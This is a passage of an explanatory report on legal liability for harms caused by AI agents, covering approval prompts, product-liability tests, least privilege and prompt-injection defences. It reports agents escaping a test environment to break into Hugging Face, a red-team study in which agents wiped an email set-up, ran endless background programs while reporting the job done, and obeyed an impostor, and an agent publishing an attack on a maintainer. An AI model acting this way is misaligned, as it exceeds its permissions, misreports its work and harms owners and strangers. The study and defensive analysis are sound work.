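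Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it used these results to justify making the automated check the default, and testers might have been more careful with their own projects. Still, its records of real use also suggest habitual clicking. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, although most of the commands are probably safe. They reject 39% of prompts that present a whole plan, which suggests that people can supervise an agent better when it asks them fewer and larger questions.

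Programmers reviewing commands are not typical consumers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve or reject each action, a second saw only the actions that an automated reviewer had flagged, and a third wrote rules in advance using "allow", "ask" or "never".

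When the agent asked about an action that went beyond the task, the first group approved it 40% of the time and the second group 46%. The third group set its own rules, and approved 67% of such actions when the agent had to ask under those rules. These participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had mostly postponed their decisions. People in all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

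These approvals are not all mistakes. The agent asked 109 people whether it could phone the airport to confirm a flight, and 98 agreed. Many travellers might welcome that call. Yan's prompts also described each action in plain language. Someone who reads that an agent wants to buy a $25 lounge pass and taps "allow" has authorised the purchase, even if it wasn't part of the original task. The study therefore gives some support to judging by what the user did.

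Real prompts can be much less clear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases actions were approved automatically, and in 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt was uninformative, typically showing a command without its effect on the files. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites older research finding that few users paid attention to or understood the permission screens for apps. It also describes a difficulty specific to agents, which is that the fact a user needs may lie outside the action they are approving. For example, sharing a document with a colleague looks harmless unless the user knows that the agent pasted bank details into it ten steps earlier.

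People also tend to trust finished work that looks right. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and a coding agent that sometimes introduced an error the basic checks did not catch. Participants failed to fix the hidden error in 43 of 71 tasks, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. More skilled programmers did better, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied 303 people and found that only 8.6% noticed when a compromised agent was deceiving them.

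The law measures carelessness against what a reasonable person would do, and if 86% of professional testers approve a dangerous command, approving one looks fairly ordinary. Courts can still decide that ordinary behaviour is not good enough. In 1932 a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios, although few tugs then had them. But tug owners could buy a radio, whereas users can't buy anything comparable that would make the fiftieth approval prompt as noticeable as the first.

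Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a faultless task came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that a warning works best immediately before the decision it concerns. A user who ignored a specific, unusual alert about the purchase that went wrong is therefore more blameworthy than one who accepted a general warning months before.

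Turning approvals off is harder to judge. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and people who do this may be avoiding hundreds of prompts. But the command for it is "--dangerously-skip-permissions", as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes, so a programmer who types it has been warned. A consumer who taps a button marked "don't ask again" has a better excuse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make these decisions, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue, so it doesn't by itself show that users want the system to decide for them in future.

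### The dispute over Grok's images

The user-conduct test should work best when users clearly mean to do harm. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X got its AI chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised images of real people, including children. The research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week to 1 January. Computer Weekly reported that 53% contained people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those images were of people presenting as women. Although Grok was generating images rather than carrying out tasks as an agent, the question of responsibility was much the same.

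X emphasised the users' responsibility. Cress and McMahon's *Ofcom investigates Elon Musk's X over Grok AI sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports that X referred the BBC to an early January statement in which its Safety account warned people against prompting Grok to make illegal content. X also said that it would permanently suspend abusive accounts and report illegal content to the police, according to Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship*.

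The UK regulator Ofcom looked at the company's conduct instead. On 12 January it opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom said its job was to judge whether services have taken "appropriate steps" to protect people. SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) explains that this included whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service.

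X then announced that it would block users from generating such images where they are illegal, and it limited image tools on Grok's X account to paying subscribers, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports that Ofcom called X's measures a "welcome development" but kept investigating. In reply to an information request made that January, Ofcom said it had issued no contravention notices to X or xAI, the company that developed Grok.

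X could make these changes for all its users at once, whereas punishing users requires identifying each one, usually after the image has spread. The people who asked for the images are no less to blame just because X could have stopped them, but a test based only on their conduct would have given X little reason to act.

The European Union's AI Act now imposes duties on both designers and users. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The provisional deal that legislators reached in May covered systems built for the purpose, systems sold without reasonable safety measures, and deployers who use systems to create such content (Law Society of Ireland, 2026, *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps*). Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*,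 gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. A company that never wanted its general-purpose system to make these images can therefore break the law by failing to prevent them, even though a user requested every one. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

The text of the ban also covers "use", but the AI Act generally exempts individuals from deployers' duties when they use AI for purely personal purposes, so someone who makes an image at home will mostly be liable under national criminal law.

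Rules aimed at companies work only if someone can enforce them. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU after its ban on such tools began. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that, just before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing it. If a site's operator is anonymous or abroad, the user may be the only person a victim can pursue. The same could be true when someone downloads free agent software, removes its safeguards and uses it against a neighbour.

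## Judging by how the system was designed

The system-design test is based on the choices the company made when designing the agent, such as which actions need approval and whether text on a stranger's web page can redirect it. If the company sells the agent without a spending cap, no customer's agent has one.

The main law here is product liability. American courts made it strict in the 1960s, and Europe did the same by legislation in 1985. Claims against companies that make AI agents will depend largely on what "defective" means for software that chooses its own steps.

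### How courts decide that a design is defective

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's design, such as one cracked bottle in a batch of thousands. An agent company usually gives every customer the same software, so most claims will concern the software's design or warnings. A claimant could argue that an agent that ignored a "check with me first" setting departed from its design, as the cracked bottle did. The claimant would then not have to propose a better design, but this argument is largely untested.

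American courts have two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The test works well for simple failures, such as an agent deleting photos when asked to tidy a folder. It is harder to apply to prompt injection, because most people don't know how safe an agent should be against hidden text. California's Supreme Court held in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) that the test applies only where jurors can tell from everyday experience what minimum safety to expect. The test also protects users less if their expectations fall. If everyone came to believe that agents lose money now and then, an agent that did so might not count as defective.

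The risk–utility test compares a design's dangers with its benefits. In the version that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1998, the claimant has to identify a reasonable alternative design. Such a design is a practical change that would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and whose absence made the product unreasonably unsafe. A claim that the agent should have asked before signing any contract might satisfy this, but a claim that it should have been more careful is too vague.

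States differ on how much the claimant has to prove. In California, a claimant can use either test. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. That would help a consumer suing an agent company, since the company has the records of how often its agents fail.

### Pricing an approval step

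Suppose an agent can sign contracts for its users, and each year one user in 1,000 loses $24,000 through a contract they did not want. The expected loss is $24 per user. An approval step would cut the chance to 1 in 10,000 and the expected loss to $2.40, saving $21.60 per user. If the step takes $8 worth of each user's time a year, the net gain is $13.60. With a million users, it would prevent 900 such losses a year. On these invented numbers, a company that left the step out would have trouble defending its design.

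The result depends heavily on whether users read the screen. If they caught only 13.6% of unwanted contracts, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, the step would cost more than it saved:

| Design | Yearly cost in time | Yearly chance of the loss | Expected loss | Total per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval step | $0 | 1 in 1,000 | $24.00 | $24.00 |
| Approval step that users mostly read | $8 | 1 in 10,000 | $2.40 | $10.40 |
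| Approval step that users mostly click through | $8 | about 1 in 1,160 | $20.74 | $28.74 |
| Approval only for contracts above $500 | $1 | 1 in 5,000 | $4.80 | $5.80 |

The $8 step is worth adding only if it catches at least a third of the unwanted contracts. A company could defend its design with evidence that users ignore such screens. The claimant's choice of alternative design could then decide the case, and a well-advised claimant would propose the one in the last row, which interrupts people less often.

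The calculation compares the agent with and without one safeguard. It leaves out the $500 a year that the agent is worth to its user, because the user could have had that benefit with the approval step too. The users' time counts as a cost even though the company does not pay for it. Courts seldom have figures this neat, and juries may not reason this way at all, but the comparison shows what each side should try to prove.

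### When a warning is enough

A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a foreseeable risk. Users learn very little from a general warning like "AI can make mistakes." They have a reason to change the settings if the warning describes a particular danger, such as "This agent can accept payment terms in your name without asking you."

Many software users click past warnings, which can weaken a later claim that a warning was badly worded. Under Florida law, for example, a claimant who never read the warning generally can't win by arguing that its wording was poor, because better wording would have made no difference. Such users may do better to argue that the warning was placed where nobody would look, or that the agent needed a safer design. American courts often hold that a warning does not excuse a company from making a reasonable design change.

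### *Garcia* and whether AI is a product

All of this assumes that an AI system is a product, which AI companies have disputed. The leading American ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer killed himself. The company argued that product liability did not apply because its app was a service.

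In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. The judge separated the app's design from the ideas and expressions in its conversations. Garcia could bring product claims over the design, including its lack of age checks or a way to report problems, and the characters' human mannerisms. The judge followed an earlier Florida ruling that treated the Lyft app as a product when a pedestrian claimed that it had distracted a driver. Other courts had ruled differently. In 2023 a California judge found that Facebook was more like a service than a product.

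This distinction should be easier to apply to agents. The company argued that the US Constitution's protection of speech covered Setzer's conversations with the chatbot, and the judge was not prepared to accept that so early in the case. When an agent pays a bill or deletes a file, the harm comes mainly from an action rather than from words, and a missing approval step is plainly part of the design.

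The judge also kept Google in the case. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the model behind the app and had played a substantial part in integrating it into the app, which could make Google liable as the maker of a component. The judge indicated that Character Technologies' use of technology similar to what Google had made public would not have been enough to support that claim. A model developer that works closely with an agent company is therefore more exposed to liability than one that only publishes its research.

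The ruling came before any trial, so the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats the decision as confirmation that courts are extending design-based reasoning from social media to standalone AI systems. That reads a lot into one trial judge's preliminary ruling, but other claimants are making similar arguments. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT in June 2026 on grounds that include strict liability and negligence, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

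### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The user-conduct test is little help here, because OpenAI was testing the agents itself and no customer had given them a task.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI knew its experimental models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the attack was therefore "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

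These allegations concern the design of the test environment and the monitoring as well as the model. The complaint states that OpenAI puts safeguards in the models it releases but leaves them out when experimenting. That can be reasonable, since a safeguard may hide what a model can do. But a company that removes one safeguard for a test has to rely more on the others.

The state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If that is true, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that it could not have expected another such incident. Under AB 316, it probably can't use the agents' autonomy as a defense.

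OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also points to its published reports and stronger safeguards. The first argument could also hurt OpenAI, because if every lab knew of the problem, OpenAI did too.

California sued under its unfair competition law and public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares, rather than under product liability. Product liability would have been an awkward fit because OpenAI was not selling the experimental models. The state wants court orders, any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay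 to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. A public-interest nonprofit has also sued over the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI is liable.

### The European Union's new Directive

The EU has settled by legislation that software is a product. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024/2853, 2024) covers software however the supplier delivers it, including over the internet from the supplier's own servers, and expressly treats AI providers as manufacturers. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to a European Parliament summary.

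That date may matter for agents already on sale, such as OpenAI's dots. If a court treats them as already on the market, the 1985 law will apply, and it was never clear how far that law covered software. But a product that undergoes a "substantial modification" counts as new for this purpose. Unless a more specific safety rule applies, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard or raises the risk. A large update could therefore bring an older agent under the new law.

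Member states also have to write the Directive into national law. Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). An EU directive does not by itself let one private party sue another, so victims there may have to rely on the old statute for a while.

The company that makes the agent is liable as its manufacturer. The model's developer is also liable if a defect in the model made the agent defective. If both are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from either. A firm that sells somebody else's agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue its EU importer or authorised representative. A company can't use contract terms to escape liability to the victim.

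**What makes a product defective.** A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers what the public at large is entitled to expect, so a particular user's low hopes do not help the company. Several of the Directive's explanations bear directly on agents:

- Foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's loss of concentration. A user who approves the fiftieth prompt without reading it looks rather similar.
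- A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.
- A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm from that behaviour.
- If an outsider exploits a weakness that makes a product defective, the manufacturer's liability does not fall. This should cover many prompt injections.

The third one answers much of Andreas Matthias's worry about learning machines. If the agent was less safe than the public could expect, a European court does not have to find that anyone could have predicted what it did.

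The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But the court presumes a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use, or if the company fails to hand over required evidence. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely, without having to explain how the AI works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

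A company escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under its control. Individual countries may remove this defence. The defence would not excuse prompt injection, which researchers have discussed publicly since 2022. A company might reply that nobody knows how to prevent prompt injection completely. That argument concerns how much safety people are entitled to expect, and it is weaker if the agent could also make large payments without asking for approval.

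The user's own fault can reduce or eliminate the award. Suppose an agent deletes a family's photos while tidying a folder, in what looks like an obvious malfunction, and restoring them costs €2,000. If the court put 30% of the fault on the user for failing to install an update that would have prevented the deletion, the user would receive €1,400.

### Why product law rarely pays for a wrong purchase

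The Directive covers the loss of private data, such as the photos, as well as death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to property. It does not cover purely financial loss, or a breach of privacy on its own. According to ActuIA, a company that sells agents is liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money.

American law has a similar limit, called the economic loss rule. Product liability generally covers injury to people and damage to property other than the product itself, and leaves purely financial losses mostly to contract law. The details and exceptions vary by state.

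| What the agent does | EU Directive | US product liability |
|---|---|---|
| Books flights for the wrong weekend | No | Usually no |
| Sends money to a fraudster | No | Usually no |
| Deletes private photos | Yes, if recovering them costs money or they are lost | Unsettled, because courts may not treat data as property |
| Publishes a stranger's medical records | No, but data protection law may apply | Usually no |
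| Turns off a heating system, so that pipes burst | Yes, for a private home | Yes, if the software counts as a product |

The limit excludes most of the losses that consumer agents are likely to cause. The family with the wrong holiday and Heyneman in Davos lost only money. In Alice's case, the Directive would cover neither the exposure of other customers' documents nor the money they lost to identity thieves. The cloud provider and Hugging Face could not use it, because only natural persons can claim compensation. Even a claim over the $24,000 contract in the earlier calculation would fail, although the missing approval step was clearly worth having.

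There are two main reasons for the limit. Financial losses can spread far from a single mistake, so a manufacturer could owe money to people it had never heard of. Buyers and sellers can also divide such losses by contract, a reason the US Supreme Court partly relied on in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a dispute over faulty ship turbines. This second reason is much less convincing for consumer agents, because a consumer who accepts an agent company's standard terms can't negotiate a warranty the way a company chartering a supertanker can, and a stranger has no contract at all.

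A user who has lost only money may still have other claims. EU law requires digital services to match their contract and consumers' reasonable expectations, but its standard remedies include a lower price or cancellation, and a subscription refund would cover little of a $24,000 debt. National contract law may allow damages. In the United States, the user might sue under a consumer protection statute or claim that the company misdescribed its agent. The user first has to find a law that covers the loss, and the risk–utility comparison is then still useful if the claim depends on whether the company took reasonable care.

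### Hindsight and missing standards

One objection to the system-design test is that any safeguard looks obvious once someone has been hurt without it. A jury sees the user who lost $24,000 but not the 999 others who lost nothing and never had to click through an approval screen. It may therefore overestimate the risk and overlook the inconvenience of the safeguard.

The law offers some protection against hindsight. Under the Directive, neither a better product on the market nor a later update is enough by itself to prove a defect. US federal courts don't let claimants use a company's later fix as proof that the earlier design was defective. The calculation should also use the chance of loss that the company could have estimated beforehand. None of this stops a juror from judging with hindsight, but it gives the company's lawyers arguments against doing so.

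The objection about hindsight is also weaker for agents than for toasters, which a manufacturer can't easily change after selling them. An agent company usually runs its software on its own servers and can change it at any time. If the company notices in March that its agent accepts payment terms without asking, and doesn't fix the problem before a user loses money in June, blaming the company doesn't depend on hindsight because it knew about the problem before the loss.

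Companies can also object that nobody has settled how safe an agent should be. Carmakers have detailed crash standards, but there are few comparable rules about when an agent should ask for approval or how vulnerable it may be to prompt injection, so two juries might reach opposite conclusions about the same design.

Courts have decided cases without settled standards before, as in the 1932 tugboat case, and they can also use competing products as evidence. ChatGPT Wallet already has an approval screen for each purchase, so another company would struggle to argue that such a screen is impossible. It could still argue that its own product serves a different purpose, such as buying cheap items in bulk, for which constant approval would be useless. Courts can therefore decide cases without settled standards, but companies need published standards to predict those decisions.

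### Whether liability deters useful products

Politicians have argued mostly about deterrence. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. Such claims can cover types of loss that the Product Liability Directive excludes. The Commission later withdrew the proposal, and *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are split over reviving the idea. It quotes a Green MEP's reply to the claim that liability harms innovation: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Italian MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for new rules.

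Chargers are an easy case because an exploding charger has no advantage over a safe one, whereas an agent that acts without asking saves its user time. A better reply is that the risk–utility test already counts the lost time. It requires a company to add a safeguard that costs users $8 a year and saves them $21.60, but not one that costs $28 and saves $24. A rule that deters products without the first safeguard is working as intended.

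The objection still holds to some extent where courts make mistakes. An agent's benefits go largely to its users, while the company pays the damages. A company that expects juries to err against it may therefore add too many approval screens or withdraw a useful feature. The pressure would be greatest on small companies, since one large award could put them out of business. But the economic loss rule already bars many of the claims that consumer agents would generate, so for ordinary purchases the greater danger is probably that product law gives companies too little reason to be careful.

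### Agents that users build from free software

The system-design test works only if a designer can be held to account. Suppose a hobbyist downloads a free AI model and a free program for controlling a browser, connects them to an email account, and asks the agent to clear out old files. The agent follows a shared link and deletes a neighbour's photos.

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, because lawmakers did not want to discourage research and volunteer work. The browser program's developers are therefore probably exempt. The hobbyist, who built the agent, isn't liable under the Directive either, because he or she did not sell it or use it commercially. The neighbour would have to sue the hobbyist for carelessness, which is a claim about the user's conduct.

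The exemption does not cover software that a company supplies for a price, or in exchange for personal data that it uses for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. If a company builds free code into an agent that it sells, the company is liable for defects in that code, even though the volunteers who wrote it are not. If the hobbyist had paid for access to a commercial model, the neighbour could sue the model's developer, but only if the model itself was defective. That would be hard to show if the problem was that the hobbyist had given the model permission to delete shared files.

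Free models from large companies are harder to classify. A company might give a model away to attract customers to its paid cloud service, and a court would have to decide whether that was a commercial activity. Heise's *Software providers beware* notes that the scope of the exemption is under discussion. It is also unclear whether a model counts as open-source software if its developer publishes the trained model but restricts its use.

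Narrowing the exemption would make more developers liable, but strict liability would probably lead many volunteers to stop publishing and still leave victims without a defendant who could pay. A volunteer who publishes a browser tool can't know which model a stranger will connect to it, can't recall the copies, and has no income from it to pay damages. The Directive allows but does not require countries to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for victims who can't recover damages because nobody is liable under it or the liable party is insolvent. Without such a scheme, the neighbour's best hope may be that the hobbyist has insurance.

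## Judging by the gap between an agent's powers and its limits

The hobbyist whose agent deleted a neighbour's photos had asked for nothing wrong, and the software may have worked just as its authors intended. The trouble was that an agent sent to clear out old files was able to delete somebody else's. The capability–constraint mismatch test starts from this kind of fact. A court applying it would ask:

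1. What could the agent do with the permissions it held at the time?
2. What could have stopped the harm, or kept it small?
3. Who set each of those permissions and constraints: the designer through a default, the user through a choice, or a third party such as a bank?

To be workable, the test for a mismatch between permissions and constraints has to compare the gap with the task. Almost every useful agent would fail if any gap counted, since even an agent that can spend only $5 could waste it. An agent ordering $40 of groceries might need a card with a $60 limit, but that task doesn't justify a $10,000 limit. The missing constraint must also be one that would have prevented the harm. A spending cap, for example, would not have kept Alice's agent out of the cloud provider's servers.

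This test can give a different answer from the other two. Suppose two people use the same agent, but one gives it a prepaid card and the other connects a savings account. The design is identical, and both users may act sensibly while using it, but an instruction hidden on a web page could cost the second user far more. The test also applies to the bank, which limits how much money can leave an account each day.

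### Least privilege

The idea comes from computer security, where in 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. They expected programs to fail sometimes and wanted each failure to do as little damage as possible. They also recommended refusing access unless someone had expressly granted it, and requiring two separate keys for sensitive actions. An approval step on a purchase works like the second key.

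In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described the harm a program can cause without such limits. A company's compiler (a program that translates code) had permission to write to a folder that also held the company's billing records. A user who had no access to those records told the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. Hardy called the compiler a "confused deputy" because it used its own authority to carry out the user's instruction. Prompt injection similarly gets an AI agent to use its own permissions to carry out an attacker's instructions.

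Least privilege is harder to apply to an AI agent than to a compiler. An engineer can list the files a compiler needs, but nobody can list in advance every website, message and payment that planning a family holiday will require. Designers therefore tend to grant broad permissions at the start. They could instead grant permissions for a single task and let them expire when it ends, but users would then have to answer more questions.

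### Measuring exposure

The size of the gap is easy to estimate for money. Suppose an agent can make 20 purchases an hour of up to $200 each, and nobody notices a problem for eight hours. It could spend 20 × $200 × 8, or $32,000. If its account holds only $12,000 and has no overdraft, it can lose at most that amount. If the user instead moves $300 into a separate account and gives the agent access to nothing else, it can lose at most $300.

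In general, the exposure is the smallest of three amounts: what the agent could spend before someone stops it, the money it can access, and any cap on total spending. The table uses the same invented agent.

| Set-up | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| Unlimited funds, no cap | $32,000 |
| Account holding $12,000 | $12,000 |
| The same account, with an alert that leads the user to stop the agent within 30 minutes | $2,000 |
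| The same account, with a bank limit of $500 a day | $500 |
| Separate account holding $300 | $300 |
| Separate account that refills itself from the main account | $12,000 |

The last row shows how one convenient setting can undo a limit. The alert can also fail, because the user must be awake to read it. Sebastian Heyneman was asleep when his agent agreed to the sponsorship.

The calculation can miss debts like Heyneman's. His agent made a promise rather than a payment, so a card limit or account balance would not have kept the debt below 24,000 francs. The calculation also can't put a monetary value on the harm from a leaked medical record or a false accusation, and it gives the worst case but not its likelihood.

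### What researchers did to six agents with broad powers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) provides some evidence on how such gaps lead to harm. It describes an experiment with six agents set up using OpenClaw, a free program that connects an AI model to messages, files and other tools. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to break them.

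Each agent ran around the clock on its own rented virtual machine rather than on anyone's personal computer. It had an email account, access to the chat service Discord, and storage for its memories. The team let the agents run any command on their machines, in some cases with administrator rights, and change any file in their workspaces, including their own instructions. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

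The paper describes 11 cases in detail. Excess power made several of them worse:

- A researcher asked an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to keep a secret and then to delete the email about it. Ash had no tool for deleting one email, so it offered to reset its whole email set-up and did so once the researcher agreed. The owner had to reinstall it, and the secret email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.
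- A researcher asked Ash to keep watch on a file. Ash started two background programs that would run forever, and reported that the job was done. In a related test, two agents told to answer each other's messages kept going for at least nine days.
- A researcher emailed attachments of about 10 megabytes each to an agent, and after about ten of them the owner's mail server stopped working. Nothing limited how much the agent would store.
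- A researcher took the name of Ash's owner on Discord and opened a new private channel. Ash accepted the impostor, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and handed over administrative access.

The first case complicates the usual advice to remove permissions. Ash could wipe its email system but could not delete a single message, so the owner might have been safer if Ash had been able to do slightly more.

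Other failures had different causes. When one agent tried to discuss Hong Kong politics, its answers broke off with errors, which the paper attributes to the model's provider. Another agent gave a stranger emails containing a Social Security number and bank details. It had to read the mailbox to do its job, so limiting who could receive the contents would have been more useful than limiting its access.

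The agents also resisted some attacks. One researcher tried more than 14 versions of a message with fake administrator commands, and the agent refused them all. Another agent refused to alter stored emails, although it shared storage with the mail server and apparently could have changed them. Under a strict mismatch test, this would still count as a gap, because only the agent's refusal protected those records.

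Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, and did not estimate how often they do. The attackers were experts with permission to attack, the team did not record every failed attempt, and people prompted most of what the agents did. The study also had no comparison group of agents with tighter permissions, so it can't show how much harm better limits would have prevented. The gap may be larger for some ordinary users than it was for the researchers, because OpenClaw on a personal computer can by default reach all the files, passwords and services on it.

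The paper lists five parties who might be at fault for Ash's email reset: the researcher who requested it, the agent, the owner, OpenClaw's developers and the model's provider. The mismatch test could narrow this list, but only with better information about who chose which settings. The paper describes unrestricted command access as one of the team's own choices for the project, but it later raises the question of whether OpenClaw's developers were to blame for granting it.

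### How often prompt injection succeeds

Such a gap causes harm only when something goes wrong, such as a prompt injection attack. In August 2025 Anthropic used 123 test cases to test an agent that operates the Chrome browser. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without special safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one test, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and the agent deleted the user's emails without asking. By November 2025 Anthropic had reduced the success rate to about 1% for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, against an attacker that adapted its methods.

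These figures are a year old and come from a company that sells the agent. Independent attackers may also succeed more often than a company's own tests suggest. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere reported breaking 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. The original papers had reported success rates close to zero for attacks on many of them.

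Even a 1% success rate can make an attack worthwhile. If the same hidden text reaches 100,000 agents, about 1,000 of them will follow it. The risk to any one user is much lower, since most web pages contain no attack, but the user can't tell which ones do.

Shapira and colleagues regard prompt injection as a structural feature of these systems, because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. OpenAI has said that the problem is unlikely ever to be fully solved. This is a good reason to judge agents by their limits. If a designer can't promise that an agent will ignore a hostile instruction, what the agent can do after obeying one matters a great deal. People can set a limit without predicting the agent's exact behaviour, so Andreas Matthias's argument about learning machines is weaker here.

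### Rules for combining powers

Some permissions that are fairly safe on their own become dangerous in combination. In June 2025 the software developer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", described a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to send information out. An agent with all three could read a hostile email, find a password-reset code in the inbox and forward the code to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

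Meta published a broader version in October 2025, called the "Agents Rule of Two". Unless a person supervises it, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

- it processes input that may be untrustworthy;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three properties should have a person's approval or some other reliable check. The third covers purchases and deletions as well as leaks, so Meta's rule is more useful for judging agents that spend money.

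A shopping agent usually has all three, because it reads merchants' pages, holds a card and an address, and places orders. Under Meta's rule it needs a check, such as the purchase approval in ChatGPT Wallet, but people tire of approving things. A designer could also split the work between two agents. The first would read the pages without access to the card, then pass a product code and price to the second, which could pay but would never see the pages. Hidden text on a page could still lead the first agent to recommend a bad product, but it could not easily give an attacker access to the card.

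Both rules deal with outsiders who take over an agent, but do little about the agent's own mistakes, such as booking flights for the wrong weekend.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an agent harmed a stranger even though it appears to have kept within the Rule of Two. The agent, called MJ Rathbun and running on OpenClaw, submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. The change responded to what Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes as a minor potential performance improvement. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* reports that Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, turned the change down because the task was open only to human contributors. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking him.

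The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's own account on The Shamblog, reproduces a statement in which the operator describes telling the agent to fix bugs in scientific software, respond to comments and blog about its work. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The operator kept the agent running for six days after the post appeared and, when complaints came in, told it to act more professionally.

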